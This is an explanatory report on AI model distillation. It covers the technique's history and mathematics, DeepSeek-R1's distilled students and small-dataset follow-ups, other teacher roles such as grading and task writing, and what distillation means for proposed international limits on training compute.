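# Distilling frontier AI models into open-weight models: how much capability transfers and whether it can be stopped

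## Teachers, students and limits on training runs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers use it to move much of a large model's ability into a model that costs far less to build or run. The technique is older than chatbots, and large AI companies routinely use it on their own products. It has recently become an issue in international politics, with US companies and agencies accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Distillation could also affect proposals to slow AI development by limiting how much computing a single training run may use, because it might let a developer stay under the limit and still gain abilities that would otherwise require a larger run.

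### How developers make and release a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The logits depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

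Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training process rewards the good ones, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check. Reinforcement learning also produced current reasoning models, which write out their working step by step, in what is called a reasoning trace,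 before the final answer.

Pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Reinforcement learning's share has grown fast since then.

A developer can release the finished model in two ways. It can publish the parameters, making the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Or the developer can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access through an online interface, called an API, where customers send text and get text back.

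### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*KDFP* (2026), a recent paper on distillation methods, traces the idea of training a small model on a large one's answers to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used synthetic data from large models to train small classifiers. The name and the classic method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). They observed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone omits this information, so they trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

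There was an obstacle. A good teacher is usually so confident that the probabilities of the wrong answers lie close to zero and barely influence the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting logits to probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and qᵢ is its probability. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are roughly 70, 21 and 9 percent, so a student can learn from the ranking of the wrong classes. The student trains at the same high temperature, then runs at a temperature of 1 after training.

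The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Distillation thus removed 72 of the 79 errors that separated student from teacher, a "gap recovered" of about 91 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone had none of the large one's protection against overfitting. A second experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for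 images of other digits.

They found much the same in speech recognition. One network alone classified 58.9 percent of short sound frames correctly, ten networks averaged together classified 61.1 percent, and a single network distilled from the ten classified 60.8 percent. These tasks had a fixed list of possible answers, and student and teacher learned from largely the same examples, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a chatbot's skills will transfer.

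### Learning from the teacher's text

The method does carry over to language models in principle, because predicting the next token is also a choice from a fixed list, namely the vocabulary. At each position t in a text, training pushes the student's distribution pₜ towards the teacher's distribution qₜ. The quantity to minimise is

Σₜ D(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

where D measures how far apart two distributions are (usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what happens when the developer can see only the teacher's text. The distribution qₜ shrinks to the one token that the teacher actually produced, with probability 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The quantity to minimise becomes −log pₜ(token), summed over the text, and this is simply supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's answers as the examples.

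Most of what people now call distillation is of this kind. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a refinement, describes fine-tuning on teacher text as the standard baseline when the teacher is proprietary. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, prefers the term "synthetic data" and argues that it is perhaps the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

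An API normally provides only the teacher's text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that matching probabilities requires the teacher's full next-token distribution and a shared tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. If the teacher cuts a word into two pieces and the student cuts it into three, their distributions do not line up position by position. The strongest closed models usually supply neither the distribution nor the tokenizer. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as teachers that researchers can reach only through text. With an open-weight teacher, anyone who runs the model can read every logit.

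Withholding the logits probably protects a provider less than it seems to. If the teacher samples tokens from its own unaltered distribution, the student's loss, −log pₜ(token), averaged over many samples, equals the divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that the student cannot change. Text therefore gives a noisy version of the signal that the logits would give, and enough of it moves the student in the same direction. Hinton and his co-authors noted that soft targets carry much more information per example, so the student needs fewer examples. Hiding the logits therefore increases the number of queries a distiller must make but does not prevent distillation.

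Text has drawbacks too. It mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing and tone, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* reports that learning both at once noticeably hurts a small student's performance. Text also contains only what the provider chooses to show, and several providers now hide their models' reasoning traces. A student learns far more from these traces than from bare answers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated in 2025 when it fine-tuned smaller models on traces from its model R1.

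### Permission and deception

Distillation is not improper in itself. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, pointed out that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model named Behemoth. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, added that academics commonly distil commercial models for research and that the companies largely accept this as long as nobody builds a competing product.

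Even critics of Chinese distillation campaigns accept that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of extracting capabilities from its Claude models, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI, use nearly the same words in their joint advisory of September 2026 on the Chinese campaigns. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning the "large-scale, covert" kind. The complaint is that the distillers used fraudulent accounts and resellers to gain access from a country where Anthropic does not sell it, for a purpose that the terms of service forbid.

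In law this is first of all a breach of contract, as Toner described it. She thought that recreating a competitor's training data by distillation could also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets. Copyright looks like a weaker basis for a claim. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can be theft at all if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, charges the US government with inconsistency, because only days before the agencies' advisory the Justice Department had argued in court that AI companies may train on copyrighted text without a licence, as fair use.

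However, permission from the teacher's owner matters very little for a limit on training, because a student model learns as much from a licensed teacher as from one accessed through a false account. An agreement that relied on companies' terms of service to restrict distillation would fail as soon as one company found it profitable to change its terms.

### What a cap limits

Developers and regulators measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. A training-run cap is a limit, in FLOP, on any one training run, and a capped state is one that has agreed to enforce such a limit within its territory. No cap is in force, but detailed drafts exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation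 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same limit for new models and a lower one, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models. It would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP.

They calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10²² operations. The same chips would take nearly two years to perform 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have exceeded the limit.

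Both drafts use computation as a proxy for ability, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Distillation makes this proxy less reliable, because much of what the student learns comes from the computation used to train the teacher, which a cap on the student's training run doesn't count. Epoch AI identifies three uses of computation behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and generating the teacher's outputs. It says existing rules typically count only the first. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. Any cap set between the amounts of computation used to train the two models would have prohibited the teacher but allowed the student.

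A treaty could count training computation differently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length argument for closing off the most powerful forms of AI, defines a distilled model's training computation to include that of its teacher. But to apply this definition, somebody would have to know that a teacher was involved, and which one.

A cap on training runs can still be useful despite distillation. DistilBERT is an old and small example, and a student that learns from text must start as a capable base model to benefit much from the teacher's answers. Toner also says that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work but cannot copy a whole model. How far a capped state could get depends on how much ability transfers, what resources the student's own training needs, and whether the state can access a teacher at all. API restrictions affect that access.

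### One-sided and universal caps

The answer also depends on who else has accepted the cap. Under a one-sided cap, some states limit their training runs while developers elsewhere keep building larger models. Each new foreign model is a better teacher, and the capped states' students can keep improving for as long as they can query it. If those teachers are available only through APIs, the companies that run them can limit this improvement by restricting access.

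The capped state may start out ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. After that, American developers would have something to gain from distilling foreign models.

Under a universal cap, nobody may train a stronger teacher with a larger run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can spread advanced abilities more widely. Under the cap, distillation would mainly let others catch up with the best models that existed when the agreement took effect. Many of those teachers would be beyond anyone's control. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had published the weights, which no API restriction can take back.

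Limits on training runs would not completely stop frontier models from improving. Students sometimes outperform their teachers. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Better algorithms also let developers achieve more with the same amount of computation. For this reason, Miotti's draft requires the thresholds to be reviewed at least once a year, and Scher and colleagues would go further by restricting research into such algorithms.

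## Training a small model on reasoning traces: the DeepSeek-R1 recipe

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models fine-tuned on traces from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the work. A revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), appeared in Nature that September with a long supplement on the training data and the distillation experiments. The recipe is simple, and within weeks of R1's release university researchers were using its traces to train their own models.

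### How DeepSeek made the traces

R1 acquired its reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and had it write 16 attempts at each problem in a set covering mathematics, programming and logic. An automatic check scored the attempts, and training made those that scored above their group's average more likely. R1-Zero, an early version trained only this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. As training went on, its traces grew longer and it more often checked and corrected its own steps.

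But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand traces in a conversational style, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a much larger set of filtered answers, and a second round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that R1 had also learned from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not copied those models' reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

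The six students learned from the same filtered set that DeepSeek used in R1's third stage. To make it, Guo and colleagues sampled several traces for each of many problems with known answers and kept only the traces that ended in the right answer. They checked some answers with fixed rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with the reference. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because people found these hard to follow. This left about 600,000 samples. The researchers added about 200,000 more on writing, translation, factual questions and other everyday tasks, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

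The final set had 804,745 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Three quarters of the samples were mathematics or code, and only 10,124 were science questions.

The teacher that generated the reasoning traces was an unfinished version of R1. The researchers sampled the traces after the first round of reinforcement learning, and the students' training data included nothing from the second.

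Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models on this set, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Each model went through the data two or three times. The researchers did not add reinforcement learning. They thought it could improve the models substantially, but wanted to show what distillation achieves by itself.

### What one trace teaches

The students' training minimised the loss given earlier for learning from a teacher's text. For a question q and a trace of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, it is

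L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the student's parameters. Tokens that the student finds unlikely add the most to the loss. The sum covers the trace and the final answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, a widely copied experiment with very few traces, left the question's own tokens out of it, since the student has no need to learn to write questions.

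Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?" and the teacher generates "17 × 6 = 92. Wait, 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the answer is 102." The probabilities below are invented to show where the learning happens. For simplicity, each number counts as one token.

| Teacher's next token | Student's probability before training | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 4.61 |
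| 60 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 42 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 102 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The student could already multiply small numbers, so "60", "42" and "102" add almost nothing to the loss. "Wait" adds the most. If training raises the probability of "Wait" from 1 to 50 percent, its contribution falls from 4.61 to 0.69. The student then becomes far more likely to stop and check its own results, so it uses the arithmetic it already knows more carefully.

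The same loss also makes the student more likely to write the mistaken "92". DeepSeek's filter would keep this trace, because its final answer is right. Such errors seem to do little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept traces with wrong final answers, reasoning that the student should learn how to work through a problem. Only 53.6 percent of their traces were correct, but their student still improved a great deal.

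Some developers adjust the training loss. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes distilled models for cybersecurity, gives reasoning tokens a weight of 0.8 and final answers and commands to software tools full weight. It also divides each trace's loss by the total weight of its tokens, so that longer traces do not count for more.

Length also causes a more practical problem, because developers usually cut off traces at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, as *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) notes. When Muennighoff and colleagues set the limit at 4,096 tokens, this cut off 74 percent of their traces, and the student scored 30 percent on AIME 2024 instead of 50. The student also wrote about 20,700 tokens per question instead of 7,000. The truncated examples often lacked the part where the teacher stops thinking and answers, so the student had little chance to learn when to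 stop.

### The six students

DeepSeek tested the students on four standard benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems with whole-number answers. MATH-500 has 500 problems from mathematics competitions, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7 percent. LiveCodeBench has programming-contest problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems that each model solved per attempt, over several attempts. DeepSeek compared the students with o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

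| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

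The number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters. The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and beat o1-mini on all four tests. It did worse than o1-mini on Codeforces, a programming-contest site with chess-style ratings, where DeepSeek put the student at 1,691 and o1-mini at 1,820. Even the 1.5B student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main non-reasoning model, which solved 9.3 percent.

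Larger students generally did better, but the starting model mattered too. The two smallest Qwen students started from Alibaba's maths-specialised models. This may be why the 7B Qwen beat the 8B Llama by five points on AIME while trailing it by two on LiveCodeBench. The 32B Qwen and the 70B Llama scored nearly the same.

DeepSeek did not list scores for Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point for its 32B student, but Muennighoff and colleagues tested a version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. It scored 26.7 percent on AIME 2024, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. Measured from those scores, distillation closed about 86 percent of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77 percent on MATH-500 and 58 percent on GPQA. The share may be lower on GPQA because its science questions demand more factual knowledge, or because science made up barely one percent of the training samples.

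These percentages are rough, and so are most comparisons between papers on AIME, where a single problem is worth more than three points. Muennighoff and colleagues list the 32B student's AIME 2024 score as 72.6 in one table and 58.3 in another. Ye, Huang and colleagues measured the instruction-following Qwen at 16.5 on the same contest, ten points below the figure in *s1*. A difference of a few points between two groups' models is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

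### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the small model could have learned to reason through reinforcement learning, as R1 had, without a teacher. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model as the distilled 32B student, and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, with 16 attempts per question. They compared the result, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the distilled student and with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size.

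| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning brought the base model roughly level with Alibaba's reasoning model, but the distilled student was far ahead of both. The model trained by reinforcement learning still trailed the student by 23 points under a majority vote, which takes the most common of 64 answers. This suggests it wasn't merely less consistent, since voting should then have closed much of the gap.

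DeepSeek concluded that distilling a strong model into a small one works very well, whereas large-scale reinforcement learning on the small model needs enormous computing power and may still do worse. It also concluded that, although distillation is economical, going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The evidence for distillation is strong, since the gap is large and appears on every test, but the evidence that small models learn poorly by reinforcement learning is weaker. Guo and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model failed to improve on AIME and fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. But in another of their experiments, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before any reasoning model existed, to 22.3 percent on AIME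 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. *LIMR* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on 1,389 well-chosen problems could match training on the full set of 8,523, and that with so little data the method could be particularly effective for smaller models. A poor choice of problems may therefore explain some of the failures.

The comparison is still encouraging for a state under a training-run cap, because distillation takes less compute. The reinforcement-learning route required the small model to generate millions of long attempts, while the distilled student only had to be trained on text that R1 had already produced. But distillation depends on somebody training the teacher, and later its successors.

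### From a thousand traces to a million

Other groups soon found that they needed fewer than 800,000 samples. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the smallest set that would work. They collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each through Google's API. They removed failed requests and badly formatted samples, which left 51,581, and then discarded every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. For most of the final 1,000, they picked a subject area at random and then a question within it, favouring those with long traces.

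Training the instruction-following Qwen 32B on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. The score rose to 56.7 percent, compared with 60.0 for the teacher model, when the researchers made the model reason longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait".

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The model scored 36.7 percent on AIME after training on 1,000 examples picked at random, and 26.7 percent after training on 1,000 picked only for variety of subject, which was no better than before training. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score to 53.3 percent, but on a 30-problem test that is indistinguishable from the 50.0 percent reached with the selected 1,000, and it took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

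Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, went further in the same direction. They started from tens of millions of mathematics problems, removed those that a small Qwen model could solve in a few tries, and kept only those on which even R1 often failed. They gathered solutions from R1, its 32B student, other models and people, studied them by hand, and selected those that explained crucial steps fully and checked intermediate results often. Trained on the resulting 817 examples, the same Qwen model reached 57.1 percent on AIME 2024 and 94.8 percent on MATH-500.

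Two of their side experiments separate the effect of the questions from that of the traces. In one, they used 500 problems with solutions of five quality grades, and students trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst. In the other, they used R1 to solve three sets of 500 problems, and a student trained on past AIME problems scored 16 points higher than one trained on easy problems.

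Both groups argue that so few examples are enough because the model already has the ability after pretraining, and the traces only bring it out. The best evidence is a third experiment in *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same design and size but poorer pretraining data, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME, compared with 57.1 percent for the newer model, so a thousand traces are enough only when the base model is already strong.

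Some of a base model's latent ability may come from other models. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that they did not add these on purpose. Any developer who trains on the recent web will collect some.

The OpenThoughts project took the opposite approach to *LIMO*. Its early dataset had 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with solutions from R1, and it later grew to more than a million. Ye and colleagues report that their Qwen model averaged 58.3 percent across ten benchmarks when trained on the 114,000 examples, and 72.8 percent when trained on their own 817. Figures from elsewhere make that margin look doubtful.

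On MATH-500, their OpenThoughts model scored 80.6 percent, barely above the 79.4 percent it scored before this training. Muennighoff and colleagues list 93.0 percent for Bespoke-32B, a model of the same size that another group trained on 17,000 examples from R1. The OpenThoughts dataset was larger, so something in the set-up probably lowered that model's score.

Whether 1,000 examples can fully replace 800,000 is unsettled. A week after releasing their model, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions. The student trained on these traces scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 50.0 percent on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's own 32B student, trained on the larger dataset, scored about the same, 58.3 and 49.6 percent, if one uses the lower of the two figures they list for it. DeepSeek's figure of 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 would put its student well ahead on that contest.

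### What comes from the teacher

In May 2025 DeepSeek again distilled R1, this time an updated version called R1-0528, into a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-8B. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this student, the earlier 7B Qwen student and a later version of LIMO to see whether distilled models reason like their teachers on new problems.

They had each distilled model answer questions from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond and split the answers into sentences. For each sentence, they computed the probability that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student gave it in context, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the teacher gave a sentence a much higher probability than the original student did, they classed it as coming from the teacher. If those two gave it similar probabilities but the distilled student's was different,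 usually higher, they called it "boosted", meaning that training had amplified something the student could already do.

Together, these two classes made up more than 70 percent of the sentences. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. Distillation therefore seems to pass on some of the teacher's habits and strengthen some of the student's own, so the claim that traces merely bring out latent ability is only partly right.

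Strengthening the student's existing tendencies did not always help. Boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct answers from the 32-billion-parameter LIMO model, but in the 7B and 8B students they were more common in wrong answers. Small models apparently have more bad tendencies to amplify, which fits the finding in *LIMO* that the 817-example method needs a strong starting model.

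### Why a stronger model can be a worse teacher

A better teacher often helps. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, keeping the questions and training the same, the student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. They also tried Claude 3.7, which is newer than R1, but it gave worse results than R1. They published no figures for that comparison.

This can happen because the loss trains the student to predict each token from the ones before it. If a teacher skips three steps and writes the result, the preceding text doesn't help the student predict that result, so the student can only guess or memorise it. In the multiplication example, a teacher that wrote "102" straight away would be right more often than one that wrote "92" and corrected itself, but the student wouldn't learn from its trace how to check a product.

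*Feyospace-v1* reports this effect in models from 2026. Even smaller students learned reliably from detailed traces produced by teachers at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7. Traces that compressed the intermediate steps worked less well, because small students copied the short form without learning the computation behind it. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from an analysis of individual cases.

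The best teacher can also depend on the subject. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama student learned slightly more from GPT-5.4 mini on school arithmetic problems but slightly more from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on competition mathematics.

Researchers disagree about how to choose traces. The GRAPE method selects traces that the student was already fairly likely to write. Liu and colleagues instead select traces with many sentences that are likely under the teacher model but not under the student, and they report gains across several teachers and students. The two approaches may suit different students, because a trace has to contain something new, but a weak student also has to be able to follow it.

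A somewhat weaker model that writes out its reasoning in full can be a better teacher than the best closed model, particularly if the student is small. Blocking access to the best closed model may therefore hinder distillers less than that model's benchmark scores suggest.

### Distilled models in 2026

The R1 students' scores are no longer impressive. Epoch AI's benchmark page for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lists scores of 64 percent on GPQA Diamond and 56 percent on a set of mock AIME problems. The best models Epoch AI lists score 96 and 100 percent, so these tests hardly separate the strongest models any more.

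Distillers now attempt harder tasks than the school-contest mathematics of early 2025. *Feyospace-v1* applies the recipe to three recent open-weight Qwen models with 27 to 122 billion parameters, using traces in which the teacher both reasons in text and uses software tools. As in DeepSeek's original experiment, the students receive no reinforcement learning afterwards. The paper's subtitle calls the resulting models "frontier cyber models".

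Traces have also become easy to obtain. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, cites public collections of about a million traces each from GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5. Anyone who downloads such a collection can follow DeepSeek's recipe without querying the teacher model.

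## Other ways to learn from a stronger model

In DeepSeek's recipe, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to copy them. A developer can also have a stronger model grade the student's work, create its exercises, demonstrate long tasks, correct its attempts token by token, or write a manual for the student to consult, which requires no training. These roles need different kinds of access to the teacher, so a restriction that stops one may barely affect another.

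| Teacher's role | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | The student's answers and a rubric | Scores for reinforcement learning | Text, throughout training |
| Task writer | Instructions and source material | Problems, tests and tool environments | Text, before training |
| Demonstrator | A task and a set of tools | A record of the teacher's session | Text, before training |
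| Corrector | The student's attempts | The teacher's probability for each token | Logits or token probabilities, throughout training |
| Author of manuals | Sample problems | Written methods or code | Text, once |

### Grading answers

In reinforcement learning, a stronger model can score answers that automatic checks cannot, such as legal arguments and summaries. The grader does not have to be stronger if it has a reference answer to compare against. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, describes a training stage with more than 20 kinds of task. For some of them, Alibaba had its older model Qwen2.5-72B score the answers against reference answers.

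Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried this with a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat. For each mathematics problem they collected four answers from the teacher and eight attempts from the student, Qwen3-4B. The teacher compared the two sets and wrote between 4 and 12 yes-or-no criteria, aimed at things its own answers did well and the student's did badly. It then marked each attempt separately. The reward was

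r = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, from 1 to 5, and vₖ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not.

One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the sum is odd. Neither of two student attempts reached this conclusion, but one earned 17 of 22 points for a correct factorisation and coherent reasoning, while the other earned 5 for a made-up derivation and a guess of 337. When the teacher gave each attempt a single overall mark instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

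Hong and colleagues put the API bill for a full run of training on these rewards at about $1,500. The training raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 24.2 to 65.0 percent with extended reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the score rose only from 70.4 to 75.4 percent, so much of the larger gain may be reasoning that Alibaba had already trained into the model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the student's score rose by less than one point, to 36.5 percent, compared with the teacher's 78.7, so grading seems to convey very little factual knowledge.

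The rubric made only a small difference. Rewarding the student with the teacher's single overall mark got it to 62.5 percent on AIME, so a distiller could do nearly as well by simply asking the teacher for that mark.

A developer may not need an outside grader for long. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having used Claude as a grader. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new model grades its own answers on tasks that are hard to check. The model learns to grade by reinforcement learning, along with its other skills, and DeepSeek says this takes only a small set of human annotations.

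### Writing tasks

The teacher can also write the student model's training exercises. This is especially useful for training agents, models that carry out long jobs with software tools. Training an agent requires environments with files, working tools, a goal and a test of success, and building thousands of them by hand is slow. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a large pipeline for generating synthetic agent data, followed by reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. According to Epoch AI, models generated the tool specifications, the tasks and the grading rubrics.

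The student learns from its own successes and failures in these environments, so the teacher only has to write a test for a correct solution, which is often easier than solving the task. The student could therefore become better than the teacher at the tasks the teacher wrote.

Developers also use models to filter existing problems. Before training Qwen3, Alibaba used one of its older models to remove questions whose answers are hard to verify and questions the older model could answer without step-by-step reasoning. Interconnects argues that most distillation is unglamorous work like this, in which a model uses many tokens to clean and refine data the developer already has.

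A small number of good tasks can improve a model substantially. Alibaba's main reinforcement-learning stage for reasoning used 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and over 170 training steps its largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent. If a foreign model had written a set of that size, the queries would hardly have stood out from ordinary API traffic, and Alibaba could have reused the problems indefinitely.

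### Demonstrating long tasks

For agents, the equivalent of a reasoning trace is a recording of a whole session, in which the developer gives the teacher a task and some tools and saves everything it does and the results. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes a common format in which the model writes some reasoning at each step and then an action, such as calling a tool or running Python code. The result becomes part of the history for the next step. The student trains only on the teacher's steps, with the history as context.

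Interconnects considers Claude's recent agent behaviour much more valuable to copy than anything earlier versions offered, because no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at navigating agent tasks. It expected that lead to shrink within months. A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to reveal the model's actions, because the customer's software must carry them out.

Long sessions also expose the main weakness of copying, which is that the student trains only on situations the teacher got into. A competent teacher rarely gets into the kind of trouble a weaker model does, so the student's first mistake puts it in a situation its training never covered, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

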